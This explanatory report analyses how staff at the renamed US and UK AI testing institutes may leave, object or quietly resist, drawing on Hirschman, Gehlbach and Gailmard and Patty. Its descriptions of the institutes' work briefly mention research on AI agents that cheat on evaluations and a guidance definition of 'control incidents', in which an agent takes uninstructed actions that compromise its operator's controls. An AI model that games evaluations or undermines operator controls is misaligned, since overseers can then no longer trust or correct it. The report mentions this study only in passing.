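# Exit, voice and quiet resistance by technical staff in redirected government agencies

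## How expert agencies are redirected, and the two AI institutes

When political leaders give a government agency a new purpose, some staff leave (exit), some argue against the change inside the agency or in public (voice), and some stay and quietly continue work they know their superiors no longer want (quiet resistance). Others comply. The economist Albert Hirschman described exit and voice in a 1970 book about firms, parties and states in decline. Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, later gave the name "guerrilla government" to career officials who work against their superiors' wishes, usually in secret.

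In 2025 political leaders changed the names and stated purposes of two small government bodies that test advanced AI systems, one American and one British. Some staff left afterwards, and much of the research continued. The experts may have limited what leaders could do with the agencies, or the leaders may have wanted the work, tolerated it, or not yet acted to stop it. Judging between these explanations requires knowing who has the authority to direct such an agency, by what means, and what changed at each institute.

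### Principals and career staff

Political scientists call an elected or appointed superior who is entitled to direct an agency its principal, such as a president, a minister or the head of a department. An agency often has several principals. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory inside the Commerce Department, so its staff answer to NIST's director, the commerce secretary and the president, while Congress funds them. These people may want different things, so an official who displeases one may be doing what another asked for.

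Political appointees arrive with the politician they serve and usually leave when that politician does. An incoming American president fills roughly 4,000 posts this way, while a British minister brings a handful of special advisers. Career staff are hired by an agency for their skills and are expected to serve successive governments.

The sociologist Max Weber compared a politician facing a trained official to an amateur facing an expert, and the comparison fits AI testing well. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test it developed with the US institute to measure how much AI models help with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts selected its 600 questions and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale then ran about 30 models on the test,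 and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject. A commerce secretary with no scientific training can make that choice, but he cannot write the questions or check the answers, and he would struggle to judge whether 67% is alarming or to tell a careful negative result from a careless one.

But a principal depends on experts only for decisions he wants to base on expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the US administration imposed export controls in 2026 on Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. The US institute appears to have tested one of them only days before. Its results seem to have had little influence compared with the views of cabinet members, White House advisers and business leaders.

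### The means of redirection

Redirection here means that an agency's principals deliberately change its purpose. They can rename it and rewrite its mission, choose who runs it, raise or cut its budget, dismiss its staff, control what it publishes, or move its work to another body.

Renaming what an agency works on is the easiest way to redirect it and may change the least. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal government's term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Agencies must use the term on websites and in correspondence, reports and policy documents, but according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, they need not alter existing regulations, contracts or grants. *We are getting a lot of pressure from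 the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) draws on internal documents and recordings of meetings to describe how senior NASA officials hurried the change through the agency's communications and digital systems. The order did not change the technology itself, so an engineer who carries on with the same project after this kind of renaming is not resisting.

Instructions can cover the content of an agency's guidance. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks in a March 2026 presentation. Appointments can change an agency's course without written instructions. Transformer reports that the White House removed a new director of the US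 AI institute in April 2026, four days into his tenure. Control of publication can deprive research of its outside audience while the work continues. In June 2026, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments.

Funding is slower to change, at least in the United States, because no single principal controls it. In mid-2026, some members of Congress tried to authorise more money for the institute but faced a House procedural rule. According to Transformer, the rule caps such authorisations at a level set by the appropriations committee, which was then $20 million.

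Principals can also leave an agency in place but move its people or decisions elsewhere. On 12 October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the US institute to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that the commerce secretary had himself invited the two men to co-manage the institute six months earlier. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices. An informal reporting line differs from a transfer, and the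 two accounts leave unclear how far the plan had gone by early November.

Redirecting an agency is easier where no statute fixes its duties. Congress has never written the US institute's responsibilities into law, although a bill before the House in 2026, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do so. The British institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was likewise created by ministers. In both countries a minister could therefore announce a new purpose without new legislation.

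### Terms of employment

An American official's protection against dismissal depends heavily on how long ago the agency hired them. Most new permanent employees in the competitive service, the ordinary part of the federal workforce, serve a one-year probationary period. In the excepted service, which agencies use for many specialist posts, the equivalent trial period commonly lasts two years. During this period, an agency can dismiss someone quickly, and the employee has very few grounds for appeal. Afterwards, the agency must usually show poor performance or misconduct, give notice, hear a reply and be ready to defend the decision before the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal. Separate rules apply to a reduction in force, in which the agency abolishes the post itself and does not have to show that the employee was at fault.

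These rules leave a young agency's staff especially vulnerable. The US institute began hiring in early 2024, so few of its recruits from outside government could have had full protection when the presidency changed in January 2025. In April 2025 Trump tightened the rules further, and probationary employees now lose their jobs when their probation ends unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest.

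The British Civil Service Code, which has its basis in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, requires civil servants to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Impartiality includes serving the government of the day to the best of their ability, whatever its party. Officials who believe that an instruction breaches the Code may report it. If the procedures do not settle the matter and they still cannot carry out the instruction, their only option under the Code is to resign. American federal employees swear an oath to support the Constitution, and the oath does not mention the president or any administration. They too must follow lawful orders, but dissenters can appeal to the Constitution as an authority above the current administration.

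### Founding and renaming

Both institutes date from November 2023, when Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government built the UK institute out of a taskforce it had set up earlier that year with £100 million. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The US institute followed from an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed days before the summit. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its task was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together in a consortium.

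On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or to carry out cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute's old name for seven months, then changed it without an intervening election and under the same prime minister and technology secretary.

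The American renaming followed a change of president. Trump revoked Biden's AI order within a week of returning to office in January 2025. On 3 June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The US Department of Commerce headed its announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In it, Lutnick attacked the use of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. A week later, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would continue to operate within NIST.

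The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It almost certainly took that name between 29 September 2026, the date of the terminology order, and 12 October, when CNA was using it. Four days later, NIST and two security agencies issued guidance on AI incidents that NIST had prepared through CAISSI, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. On 28 October, FedScoop called the institute "recently renamed". From the dates and the wording, it is fairly safe to infer that the order prompted the new name.

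### The old and new missions compared

The AI Security Institute's current description of itself closely matches the UK institute's founding document of November 2023. The description is undated, but it names an interim director who took office in September 2025, so it dates from after the renaming.

| | UK institute at its founding | UK institute now |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, so that they can keep the public safe |
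| Testing | Evaluate advanced systems | Test leading systems before and after release, and work with companies on their safety and security |
| Research | Foundational research on AI safety | In-house research on solutions, and more than £15 million in grants |
| Information | Exchange between government, companies, academics and other countries | Inform policymakers in the UK and allied governments |
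| Subjects | Dangerous uses, effects on society (including bias), system security, loss of control | Cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, influence on people, resilience of society |

The UK institute's published mission clearly omits bias. It retains the earlier concern with loss of control under three headings: alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee systems that do not) and autonomy (whether systems can evade attempts to control them). Alignment research at the institute today is therefore part of its mission and need not be explained as staff resistance.

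The American texts changed more. The left column of the next table combines the aims that Investing News Network reports, the strategy the institute published in May 2024, and the partnerships it formed later that year. The right column follows the current mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| | US institute under Biden | US institute now |
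|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Guidance | Develop and spread safety practices; standards for transparency, robustness and reliability | Guidelines on the security of systems; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Testing | Assess the risks of advanced models, under voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements and unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
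| Foreign systems | No separate aim | Assess adversaries' systems, their adoption and the state of competition; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other agencies | Lead a taskforce on national security testing | Develop and run tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Abroad | Build a network of national safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; secure US dominance of standards |

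Voluntary agreements with developers, national security testing and cooperation between agencies all continued. The stated customer changed from the public to industry, foreign rivals became a separate topic, and the position on international matters nearly reversed.

Almost all of this happened in June 2025. The opening sentence of today's mission statement matches the one NIST showed its advisers that month, except that "SI" has replaced "AI", and the remaining tasks match those in news reports from the time. The current text still says "Department of Defense", although NIST was already writing "DoW" (Department of War) in March 2026, so someone seems to have replaced "AI" and left the rest alone. The autumn 2026 renaming therefore looks much more like NASA's than Lutnick's.

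The institute's mission statement is also an imperfect guide to its work. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST gave the institute five focus areas: the spread of AI through the US economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of US AI from adversaries. None of these mentions safety, but the presentation also covered tests of dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and research on how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) cheat on evaluations. The incident guidance of October 2026 is even closer to the old agenda. According to the National Law Review, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The mission statement allows for such work because it introduces its list of risks with "such as". The principals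 allowed it too, since two other federal agencies put their names to the guidance.

### Budgets and size

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that Congress allots the US institute $10 million a year. An unsigned reference page, *US AI Safety Institute*, lists the same figure for the institute's first budget in March 2024. If that is right, the regular allocation has not grown since.

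Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets differ, mainly because some include a loan to the American one. Transformer reported in mid-2026 that the UK institute had almost six times the funding of its US counterpart, while the Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British. The US institute received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government systems. Transformer adds half of the loan to the $10 million appropriation, for a total of about $15 million in 2026, while the Associated Press counts only the appropriation. At an illustrative rate of $1.33 to the pound, the UK institute's £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times the larger American figure and 8.8 times the smaller. Exchange rates and rounding can account for the remaining differences. The smaller figure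 is a better measure of what Congress has committed to, since a loan is not a standing budget.

Headcounts are harder to compare. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as its US counterpart, but gives no number for either. Dividing the UK institute's figure of 100 by three would suggest a US staff of about 30, but the 100 excludes the UK institute's policy, operations and strategy teams, which the ratio may include. The US institute also draws on people it does not employ through its taskforce on national security testing, which brings in experts from the energy, defence and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Even so, the US institute is small enough by any count that losing a few senior specialists would matter.

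## Hirschman's theory of exit, voice and loyalty applied to government

When a small agency loses a senior specialist, it loses the objections that person would have made as well as their skills. Hirschman built his 1970 book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, around this double loss, which he had noticed in the 1960s while studying Nigeria's railway. The railway ran badly despite competition from lorries. The shippers who minded most about bad service had already moved to lorries and no longer complained, and the lost revenue hardly troubled the railway's managers because they could fall back on public money.

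### Who leaves first

Hirschman's argument starts with an organisation that gets worse at what it does. He thought such lapses were common and mostly repairable, and he asked what prompts leaders to repair them. Customers or members notice the decline at different times. Some leave, and managers see sales or membership fall. Others complain, which takes more effort and may achieve nothing. Managers learn only that something is wrong when people leave, but they can learn what it is from complaints.

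Exit and voice can each lead to repairs, but each can weaken the other. Few people bother to complain if leaving is easy. Members who expect complaints to succeed stay, so managers never feel the shock of losing them. Exit also works best in moderation. Hirschman wanted some customers to be alert enough to leave early and others slow enough to stay, because the slow ones give the firm the time and money to recover.

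When quality falls, the first customers to leave may be those who valued it most, provided they can find something better at a higher price. A price rise, by contrast, first drives away those who barely thought the goods worth buying. Hirschman's example was schooling. Parents who care most about education move their children from a declining state-run school to a private one, and the state-run school loses the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it.

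In a government laboratory, the scientist who first notices that testing has become careless may also be the one companies most want to hire. But commitment to the agency's mission does not always come with employability, because a devoted chemist may have skills that only governments pay for, and a brilliant one may be indifferent to the mission. Researchers need personnel records to determine whether the best people leave first.

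Hirschman had seen the pattern in his own life. Heins (2020) quotes a 1974 preface in which he recalled that most young Jews, himself included, left Germany after Hitler took power, leaving behind a severely weakened community. He suggested that the book's true origin might be "a carefully repressed sense of guilt", but he also wrote that effective protest had been impossible whether people left or stayed. His account therefore supports the claim about who leaves, but not the idea that staying would have helped.

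### Loyalty and the official who does not resign

Loyalty slows exit. An attached member puts up with decline for a while in the hope of reversing it, and uses the time to complain. Loyalty also gives force to a threat to leave, if the member is able to carry it out. Members with no attachment simply leave, so leaders have most reason to listen to those who would rather stay but might really go. Hirschman thought loyalty was most useful where a close substitute exists, because members would otherwise leave over small failings that they could have helped to fix.

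Exit is more complicated in government because officials who leave are still affected by what their agencies do. A shopper who changes brands no longer has to use the bad product, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. An AI tester who moves to a company is still exposed to dangers that the government fails to catch. If she believes the agency will get worse without her, she has a reason to stay even when she can no longer improve it.

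Hirschman saw a trap in this reasoning. The worse the policy becomes, the more easily an official can tell himself that only his presence prevents something worse, so resigning gets harder each month. Hirschman accepted that a state that can do enormous harm may need some doubters in office when a crisis comes, but he thought officials were much more likely to stay too long than to leave too soon. He also pointed out that an official who resigns can go on opposing the policy from outside.

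Hirschman's main evidence came from the Vietnam War. In 1968 James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House, published an article in *The Atlantic* about how President Johnson's administration had absorbed its internal critics. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against escalation, and his colleagues made him their official devil's advocate. They occasionally asked him to state his case, so that he could feel he had done his duty and they could feel they had heard the other side, but the escalation continued. Johnson greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

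Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. Hirschman explained that it works because once everyone knows what the dissenter will say, they can discount it in advance. The dissenter also has to behave as a member of the team, which means giving up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in public. Thomson was recalling events he had taken part in, and nobody can know whether an early public resignation by Ball would have changed the war. Ball and Moyers were also political appointees who spoke to the president in person. Few people would notice a career chemist's resignation from NIST, although she might be much harder to replace.

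### A decision rule for one scientist

Hirschman treated the choice between leaving and speaking up as a choice between a fairly certain gain and a gamble. For a single employee, a simple version is to speak up when

*p* × *B* − *C* > *E*

Here *p* is the probability that speaking up works, *B* is what success would be worth to her, *C* is the harm she expects from speaking up and *E* is the value of leaving. She values each option relative to staying and keeping quiet, which counts as zero. If leaving and speaking up are both worth less than zero, she stays and keeps quiet.

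Suppose a government scientist earns $160,000 and a company offers her $220,000. If she left, she would lose useful work, colleagues, job security and an agency she is attached to, which she values at $50,000 a year in total, so leaving is worth $10,000 a year to her. Her principals have just cancelled a testing programme, and having it back would be worth $100,000 to her. She thinks she has a 20% chance of persuading them, which is worth $20,000. From this she subtracts $2,000 for the time and strain of speaking up, and $5,000 for a 5% risk of a punishment that she would count as a $100,000 loss. Speaking up is therefore worth $13,000, slightly more than leaving, so she chooses to speak up.

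| Outside salary | Risk of punishment | Value of leaving | Value of speaking up | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $220,000 | 5% | $10,000 | $13,000 | Speak up |
| $300,000 | 5% | $90,000 | $13,000 | Leave |
| $220,000 | 20% | $10,000 | −$2,000 | Leave |
| $160,000 | 20% | −$50,000 | −$2,000 | Keep quiet |

If she had an offer of $300,000, she would have to be more than 97% sure of success for speaking up to be a better choice than leaving. When the risk of punishment rises to 20%, she leaves if she has a good offer and otherwise stays silent. An observer who saw only her silence might think she supports the new policy.

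Hirschman noted that people can speak first and leave later, but cannot easily do the reverse, because leaving ends their chance to argue from inside. If the company keeps its $220,000 offer open, the scientist can try to persuade her principals and leave if she fails. At the lower risk of punishment, that plan is worth $21,000: $20,000 from the chance of success, plus 80% of the $10,000 from leaving, minus $7,000 in costs. With a $300,000 offer, leaving at once would still be slightly better, worth $90,000 against $85,000 for speaking first.

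### When leaders respond to the threat

The scientist's principals may listen more carefully because she has another offer, but the rule treats her chance of success as fixed. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, included the leaders' response in the calculation. He described a state and its citizens, but meant the model to cover any organisation whose members can leave, so it can also be applied to staff and their principals.

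The two sides disagree over a policy, *x*, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The staff receive *x* and the principals receive 1 − *x*. If the staff leave, they receive *s* and the principals receive *g*. These add up to less than 1, so there is always some policy that both sides prefer to a walkout. The staff first decide whether to pay a cost, *w*, to organise themselves. If they organise, they bargain with the principals, and the two sides share equally what they gain by avoiding a walkout. The policy is then (1 + *s* − *g*)/2. If they do not organise, the principals make a single offer and need only match what the staff would get by leaving, so the policy is *s*. Organising is worthwhile when

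*w* < (1 − *s* − *g*)/2

If *s* is 0.3, *g* is 0.2 and *w* is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.25, so the staff organise. They win a policy of 0.55 and keep 0.35 after the cost of organising, which is better than the 0.3 they would get by staying silent. If outside employers then raise their pay and *s* goes up to 0.5, the right-hand side falls to 0.15 and organising is no longer worthwhile. The principals offer 0.5, and the staff accept it quietly. The staff are better off than before, but the policy has moved slightly away from what they wanted. Had they already been organised when outside pay went up, they could have bargained for 0.65. Good outside jobs therefore strengthen the bargaining position of staff who are already organised, but discourage other staff from organising.

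The staff's choice also depends on how much the principals lose when people leave. If *s* stays at 0.3 but *g* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 because the principals care less about losing people, the right-hand side drops to 0.1 and the staff again stay silent. Gehlbach gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where workers often put up with long delays in their wages. Late payment was concentrated among employers who dominated their local labour markets and had little to fear if workers left.

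He uses the same model to separate two kinds of loyalty. One makes leaving more painful and so lowers *s*. In the example, a drop from 0.5 to 0.3 makes the staff speak up, but they end up with 0.35 instead of 0.5 because the principals can exploit their reluctance to leave. The other kind makes speaking up feel like a duty and so less of a burden, which lowers *w*. If *s* stays at 0.5 and *w* falls to 0.1, the staff organise, win 0.65 and keep 0.55. Officials may call themselves loyal because they would never leave the agency or because they feel obliged to defend its work, but only the first kind of loyalty weakens their position against the principals.

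In the model, leaders always gain by making it harder for their members to organise. Restricting exit lets leaders concede less, but it also makes members more likely to organise. The same calculation could lead principals to restrict what staff may publish while making it easy for them to resign.

Gehlbach assumed that all members are alike and that everyone knows what everyone else wants, so leaders in the model always concede just enough to keep anyone from leaving. In a real agency, some people resign and their colleagues stay, but the model shows that a threat can change policy without anyone carrying it out. Gehlbach concluded that counts of departures and complaints reveal little by themselves, and that the policy leaders choose matters more. A list of resignations from the AI institutes therefore cannot show whether staff limited their principals. One would also need to know what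 the principals then decided about testing.

### East Germany and the 1993 revision

In 1970 Hirschman had treated exit and voice mainly as competing responses, and for decades East Germany seemed to support this view. West Germany shared East Germans' language and gave them automatic citizenship. According to Gehlbach, at least 10,000 people a year moved west even after the Berlin Wall went up. The East German government encouraged some of its most outspoken opponents to leave, and organised opposition was weaker than in neighbouring communist states.

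In 1989 East Germans fled and demonstrated in large numbers at the same time. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig who had watched the protests there, pointed out that this contradicted Hirschman's theory. Hirschman (1993) took up the objection in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* and traced how exit and voice had come to reinforce each other.

The change was clearest in Dresden. *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism* reproduces a passage in which Hirschman described crowds near the railway station in October, some chanting "we want out" and others "we're staying here". On 8 October a young priest persuaded a police official to let the protesters appoint representatives, who became known as the group of twenty. The shift from a desperate push to leave to an organised delegation had taken five days. Activists later told Hirschman that "we're staying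 here" could also mean "you won't get rid of us".

His explanation relied partly on information. When the government failed to stop people leaving, those who remained could see that its authority was weakening, and protest looked less dangerous. The departures may also have shown people how many of their neighbours were unhappy. Those most attached to the country felt a growing need to speak up as others abandoned it. But after enough people had left, too few remained to protest. Gehlbach cites a study by the sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim, who found that protest rose with emigration in places where few people had left and fell with it where many had.

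A few resignations from an agency could embolden the remaining staff in the same way, especially if the principals react mildly, while a large wave could leave nobody to object. The effect is probably weaker in a team of a few dozen, where colleagues already know one another's opinions. In 2000, Keith Dowding and colleagues reviewed three decades of research on the wider theory and, as Gehlbach reports, found the empirical support disappointing.

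### Redirection is not the same as decline

Hirschman mostly wrote about decline that everyone would recognise, such as late trains or bad schools. A redirection, however, may be a lawful change of purpose that some staff and many voters consider an improvement. When ministers dropped bias from the UK institute's published mission, a researcher who studied bias could reasonably have seen a loss, while a specialist in cyberattacks might have welcomed the sharper focus.

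He did consider disagreements of this kind in one chapter of the 1970 book. His example was a political party that moves towards the centre to win votes. Its most committed supporters dislike the move but have no other party to join. Hirschman argued that people with nowhere else to go have the strongest reason to fight from inside, whereas other theorists had assumed that the party could safely ignore them. He pointed to the Republican activists who won the 1964 presidential nomination for Barry Goldwater. By the same reasoning, scientists whose skills only a government can use may be its most persistent critics.

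Even so, the managers of a failing firm want their customers back and treat departures as a warning. Principals who have deliberately changed an agency's purpose may instead take resignations as a sign that the change is working, since they can now hire people who prefer the new mission. In Gehlbach's terms, *g* may be so high that *s* and *g* add up to more than 1. Both sides then do better if the staff leave, and the staff have nothing to bargain with. Hirschman's essay on East Germany quotes Bertolt Brecht's satirical question of whether it would be simpler for the government to dissolve the people and elect another. Principals can do something close to this with an agency's staff by replacing those who leave.

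Objections lose force for a similar reason. According to Public Books' *Listen Closely*, Hirschman was an optimist who assumed that governments and firms would heed people pressing them to change. A manager may not know that his trains run late until passengers complain, but a minister who ordered an agency to stop studying something already knows the work has stopped, so the experts' protests may tell him nothing new.

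The theory still applies where the old and new missions need the same skills. If the specialists who run the US institute's cyber, biological and chemical tests left and the results became unreliable, the principals would be failing by their own standards. Staff who do such work have some bargaining power, but even distinguished staff have very little if the principals have abandoned their subject.

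Agencies also lack customers who can leave. Citizens cannot choose another government's testing body, and its funding comes from Congress or the Treasury, much as public funds protected the Nigerian railway. The US institute has a partial substitute, because AI developers submit their models voluntarily and could stop. But a developer might withdraw because the tests had become stricter, so its exit would not reliably signal decline. The agency's staff are best placed to notice when the tests get worse, but they may have to risk their jobs to say so.

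### Neglect as a fourth response

Hirschman's scheme has no clear place for someone who stays, says nothing and stops trying. Loyalty is an attachment that people can act on in different ways. Gehlbach cites the political philosopher Brian Barry, who objected in 1974 that loyalty might simply increase a member's capacity to "suffer in silence".

In 1982 the psychologist Caryl Rusbult and two colleagues, who were studying unhappy romantic relationships, added neglect as a fourth response. Dan Farrell applied their scheme to jobs the following year. The scheme sorts responses by whether a person acts or waits, and by whether the response tends to preserve or damage the relationship.

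| | Tends to preserve the relationship | Tends to damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Voice | Exit |
| Passive | Loyalty: waiting for things to improve | Neglect: letting things get worse |

An employee who neglects a job may arrive late, make more mistakes or spend working hours on private business. In government, neglect largely overlaps with shirking, or putting less effort into assigned work than the job requires. Marissa Golden used the four categories of exit, voice, loyalty and neglect in 1992 to study how career officials responded to President Reagan's attempts to control their agencies.

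Neglect fits easily into the decision rule. The scientist in the last row of the table has no better job to go to and faces a serious risk if she objects. She can still make silence more bearable by doing less, and a principal who cannot judge her work will struggle to notice. Neglect is therefore likely in expert agencies.

The labels work less well after a redirection, because staff and principals no longer agree on what they are preserving. A scientist who puts in full days on a cancelled testing programme fits none of the four categories, since she has not left, complained, waited or slackened. Her work is quiet resistance if she knows that her principals want the programme stopped and hides the work from them, and permitted continuation if they know about it and let her carry on.

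## When experts leave: causes and effects of exit

An agency's staff list looks the same whether a scientist resigns over a cancelled programme or leaves for a better-paid job. A scientist who resigns over the programme may never tell anyone why. *Bureaucratic Exit and Loyalty under Trump*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that officials do not have to explain a resignation. Some prefer to leave quietly so that they can return under another president.

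Other officials resign publicly and say why. Some accept a buyout, which is money or paid leave in return for leaving by a set date. An agency may also dismiss people or abolish their posts. This is removal rather than exit, because the principal made the choice, but it also reduces the staff.

### Resignations, buyouts and removals

The US Digital Service lost staff through both dismissals and a joint resignation within a month. It was a White House unit of engineers and designers, founded in 2014 to repair government websites and software. In January 2025 President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and made it the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign. The administration dismissed about 40 of its staff in mid-February. On 25 February, 21 of the roughly 65 remaining staff resigned in a joint letter to the White House chief of staff, which the Associated Press obtained. They wrote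 that they could no longer keep their oath to serve the public and uphold the Constitution at the US DOGE Service, and that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or endanger personal data.

The letter combined exit with voice. The signatories gave a reason for leaving that leaders and reporters could not mistake for a pay dispute, and 21 signatures were more persuasive than one. But they also gave up the chance to argue from inside, and some may have expected to lose their jobs soon anyway. About 60 names on the staff list at the beginning of February were missing by the end of the month, but the lists alone don't show who resigned in protest and who was dismissed by the administration.

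Political leaders can further blur the line between voluntary and forced departures by making a job unbearable. Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker recount in *Executive Control and Turnover in the Senior Executive Service* how Fred Malek, an aide to President Nixon, circulated a manual on getting career officials to leave without formally dismissing them. One method was to give them projects that required constant travel or a move to another city. In 2017 the Interior Department moved a policy analyst who worked on climate change adaptation into an accounting office. If an official in that position resigns, the records show a voluntary departure.

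Even the best research data do not distinguish between kinds of departure. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, followed the careers of more than three million federal employees and counted people as leaving in the last year they appeared in the records. This measure does not separate retirements, protest resignations and dismissals. It also counts transfers to the Central Intelligence Agency as departures, because the data do not cover that agency's staff.

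Totals are even harder to interpret because the job market changes from year to year. The Washington Post estimated that 71,285 career staff quit or retired in the first six months of Trump's first term, about 20,000 more than under President Obama in 2009. Yale Journal on Regulation treated the figure as evidence of an exodus, but 2009 was a deep recession year, when unemployment was roughly four percentage points higher and people held on to their jobs. In the working-paper version of their study, Bolton and colleagues estimated that each extra percentage point of local unemployment lowers the yearly departure rate of federal employees by about 0.1 points. In a workforce of two million, a four-point difference would account for about 4,000 departures in six months, or a fifth of the gap. An older workforce, closer to retirement, could account for some of the rest.

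### Influence as a form of pay

Many experts could earn more elsewhere, so why good ones stay in government needs explaining. Gailmard and Patty (2007) argue in *Slackers and Zealots* that some accept influence over policy in place of money. Their model has a legislature (the principal) and an official who may serve for two periods. The official is either a "zealot", who cares about policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay but is not necessarily lazy.

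The outcome of a policy depends partly on conditions that the legislature cannot foresee. An official can learn to read those conditions, but learning takes effort and the knowledge is worth less outside the agency. The legislature decides how much discretion to give the official, meaning how far the official may move policy from the legislature's own choice.

Suppose, for illustration, that the legislature wants an outcome of 0, a zealot wants 0.5, and conditions are equally likely to push the outcome up or down by 1. An official who cannot tell which will happen misses either target by 1 on average. Now suppose the zealot is an expert who can tell, and she may adjust policy by up to 1. When conditions push the outcome up, she subtracts 0.5 and gets the 0.5 she wants. When they push it down, she adds the full 1 and the outcome is 0, which is what the legislature wants. Each side now misses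 its target by only 0.25 on average, so the legislature tolerates some bias in return for far more accurate policy.

The expert is therefore 0.75 better off than she would be with an ignorant successor. But her successor might instead be a zealot who learns the job. If half of the likely successors are zealots, she expects to lose only half as much by leaving, or 0.375. Suppose she would give up $80,000 a year to bring policy one full unit closer to her ideal. Staying is then worth $30,000 a year to her, so she leaves for a job that pays $40,000 more. If only a fifth of the likely successors are zealots, staying is worth $48,000 and she turns the job down. Gailmard and Patty compare expert administration to a public good, which each person has less reason to make sacrifices for when many others would provide it.

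If the legislature gives neither an expert nor her successor any discretion, her knowledge changes nothing and she will leave for any better-paid job. Slackers never acquire expertise, and they leave in any case because the model assumes that they don't care about influence and that outside pay is higher by the second period. The legislature must therefore choose between experts with views of their own, who stay and bend policy somewhat towards those views, and clerks who follow instructions, learn little and soon move on. Gailmard and Patty call the first outcome politicized competence.

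Job security matters because officials will not spend years learning a specialism if they expect to lose their posts before they can use it. In *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, the policy scholar Donald Moynihan cites historical evidence from the US Post Office, whose performance improved after civil service rules reduced turnover, especially in election years.

The model also implies that leaders will not always make concessions to keep their experts. When the two sides disagree strongly, or when the subject involves little uncertainty, the legislature may be better off with clerks. A principal who redirects an agency has often just discovered or created such a disagreement, and may withdraw the experts' discretion knowing that they will leave.

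Gailmard and Patty's model fits scientists who test AI models imperfectly, since companies will pay for much of what these scientists know. Gailmard and Patty accept that the labour market rewards portable skills, and their argument holds as long as part of an official's expertise loses its value outside government. But when outside pay is higher, the agency has to offer more influence to keep the same person. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) conclude from a model of pay and promotion that the rules that keep committed staff are quite different where private employers value what those staff have learned.

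Surveys of American officials support the idea that influence helps to keep people. In *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, Bertelli and Lewis (2013) used a 2007–2008 survey of federal executives and found that they were more likely to intend to leave when their agency's senior staff had little say over policy. Good outside options also made them more likely to plan to leave, unless they had invested heavily in skills specific to the agency. However, many people who say in surveys that they intend to leave never do.

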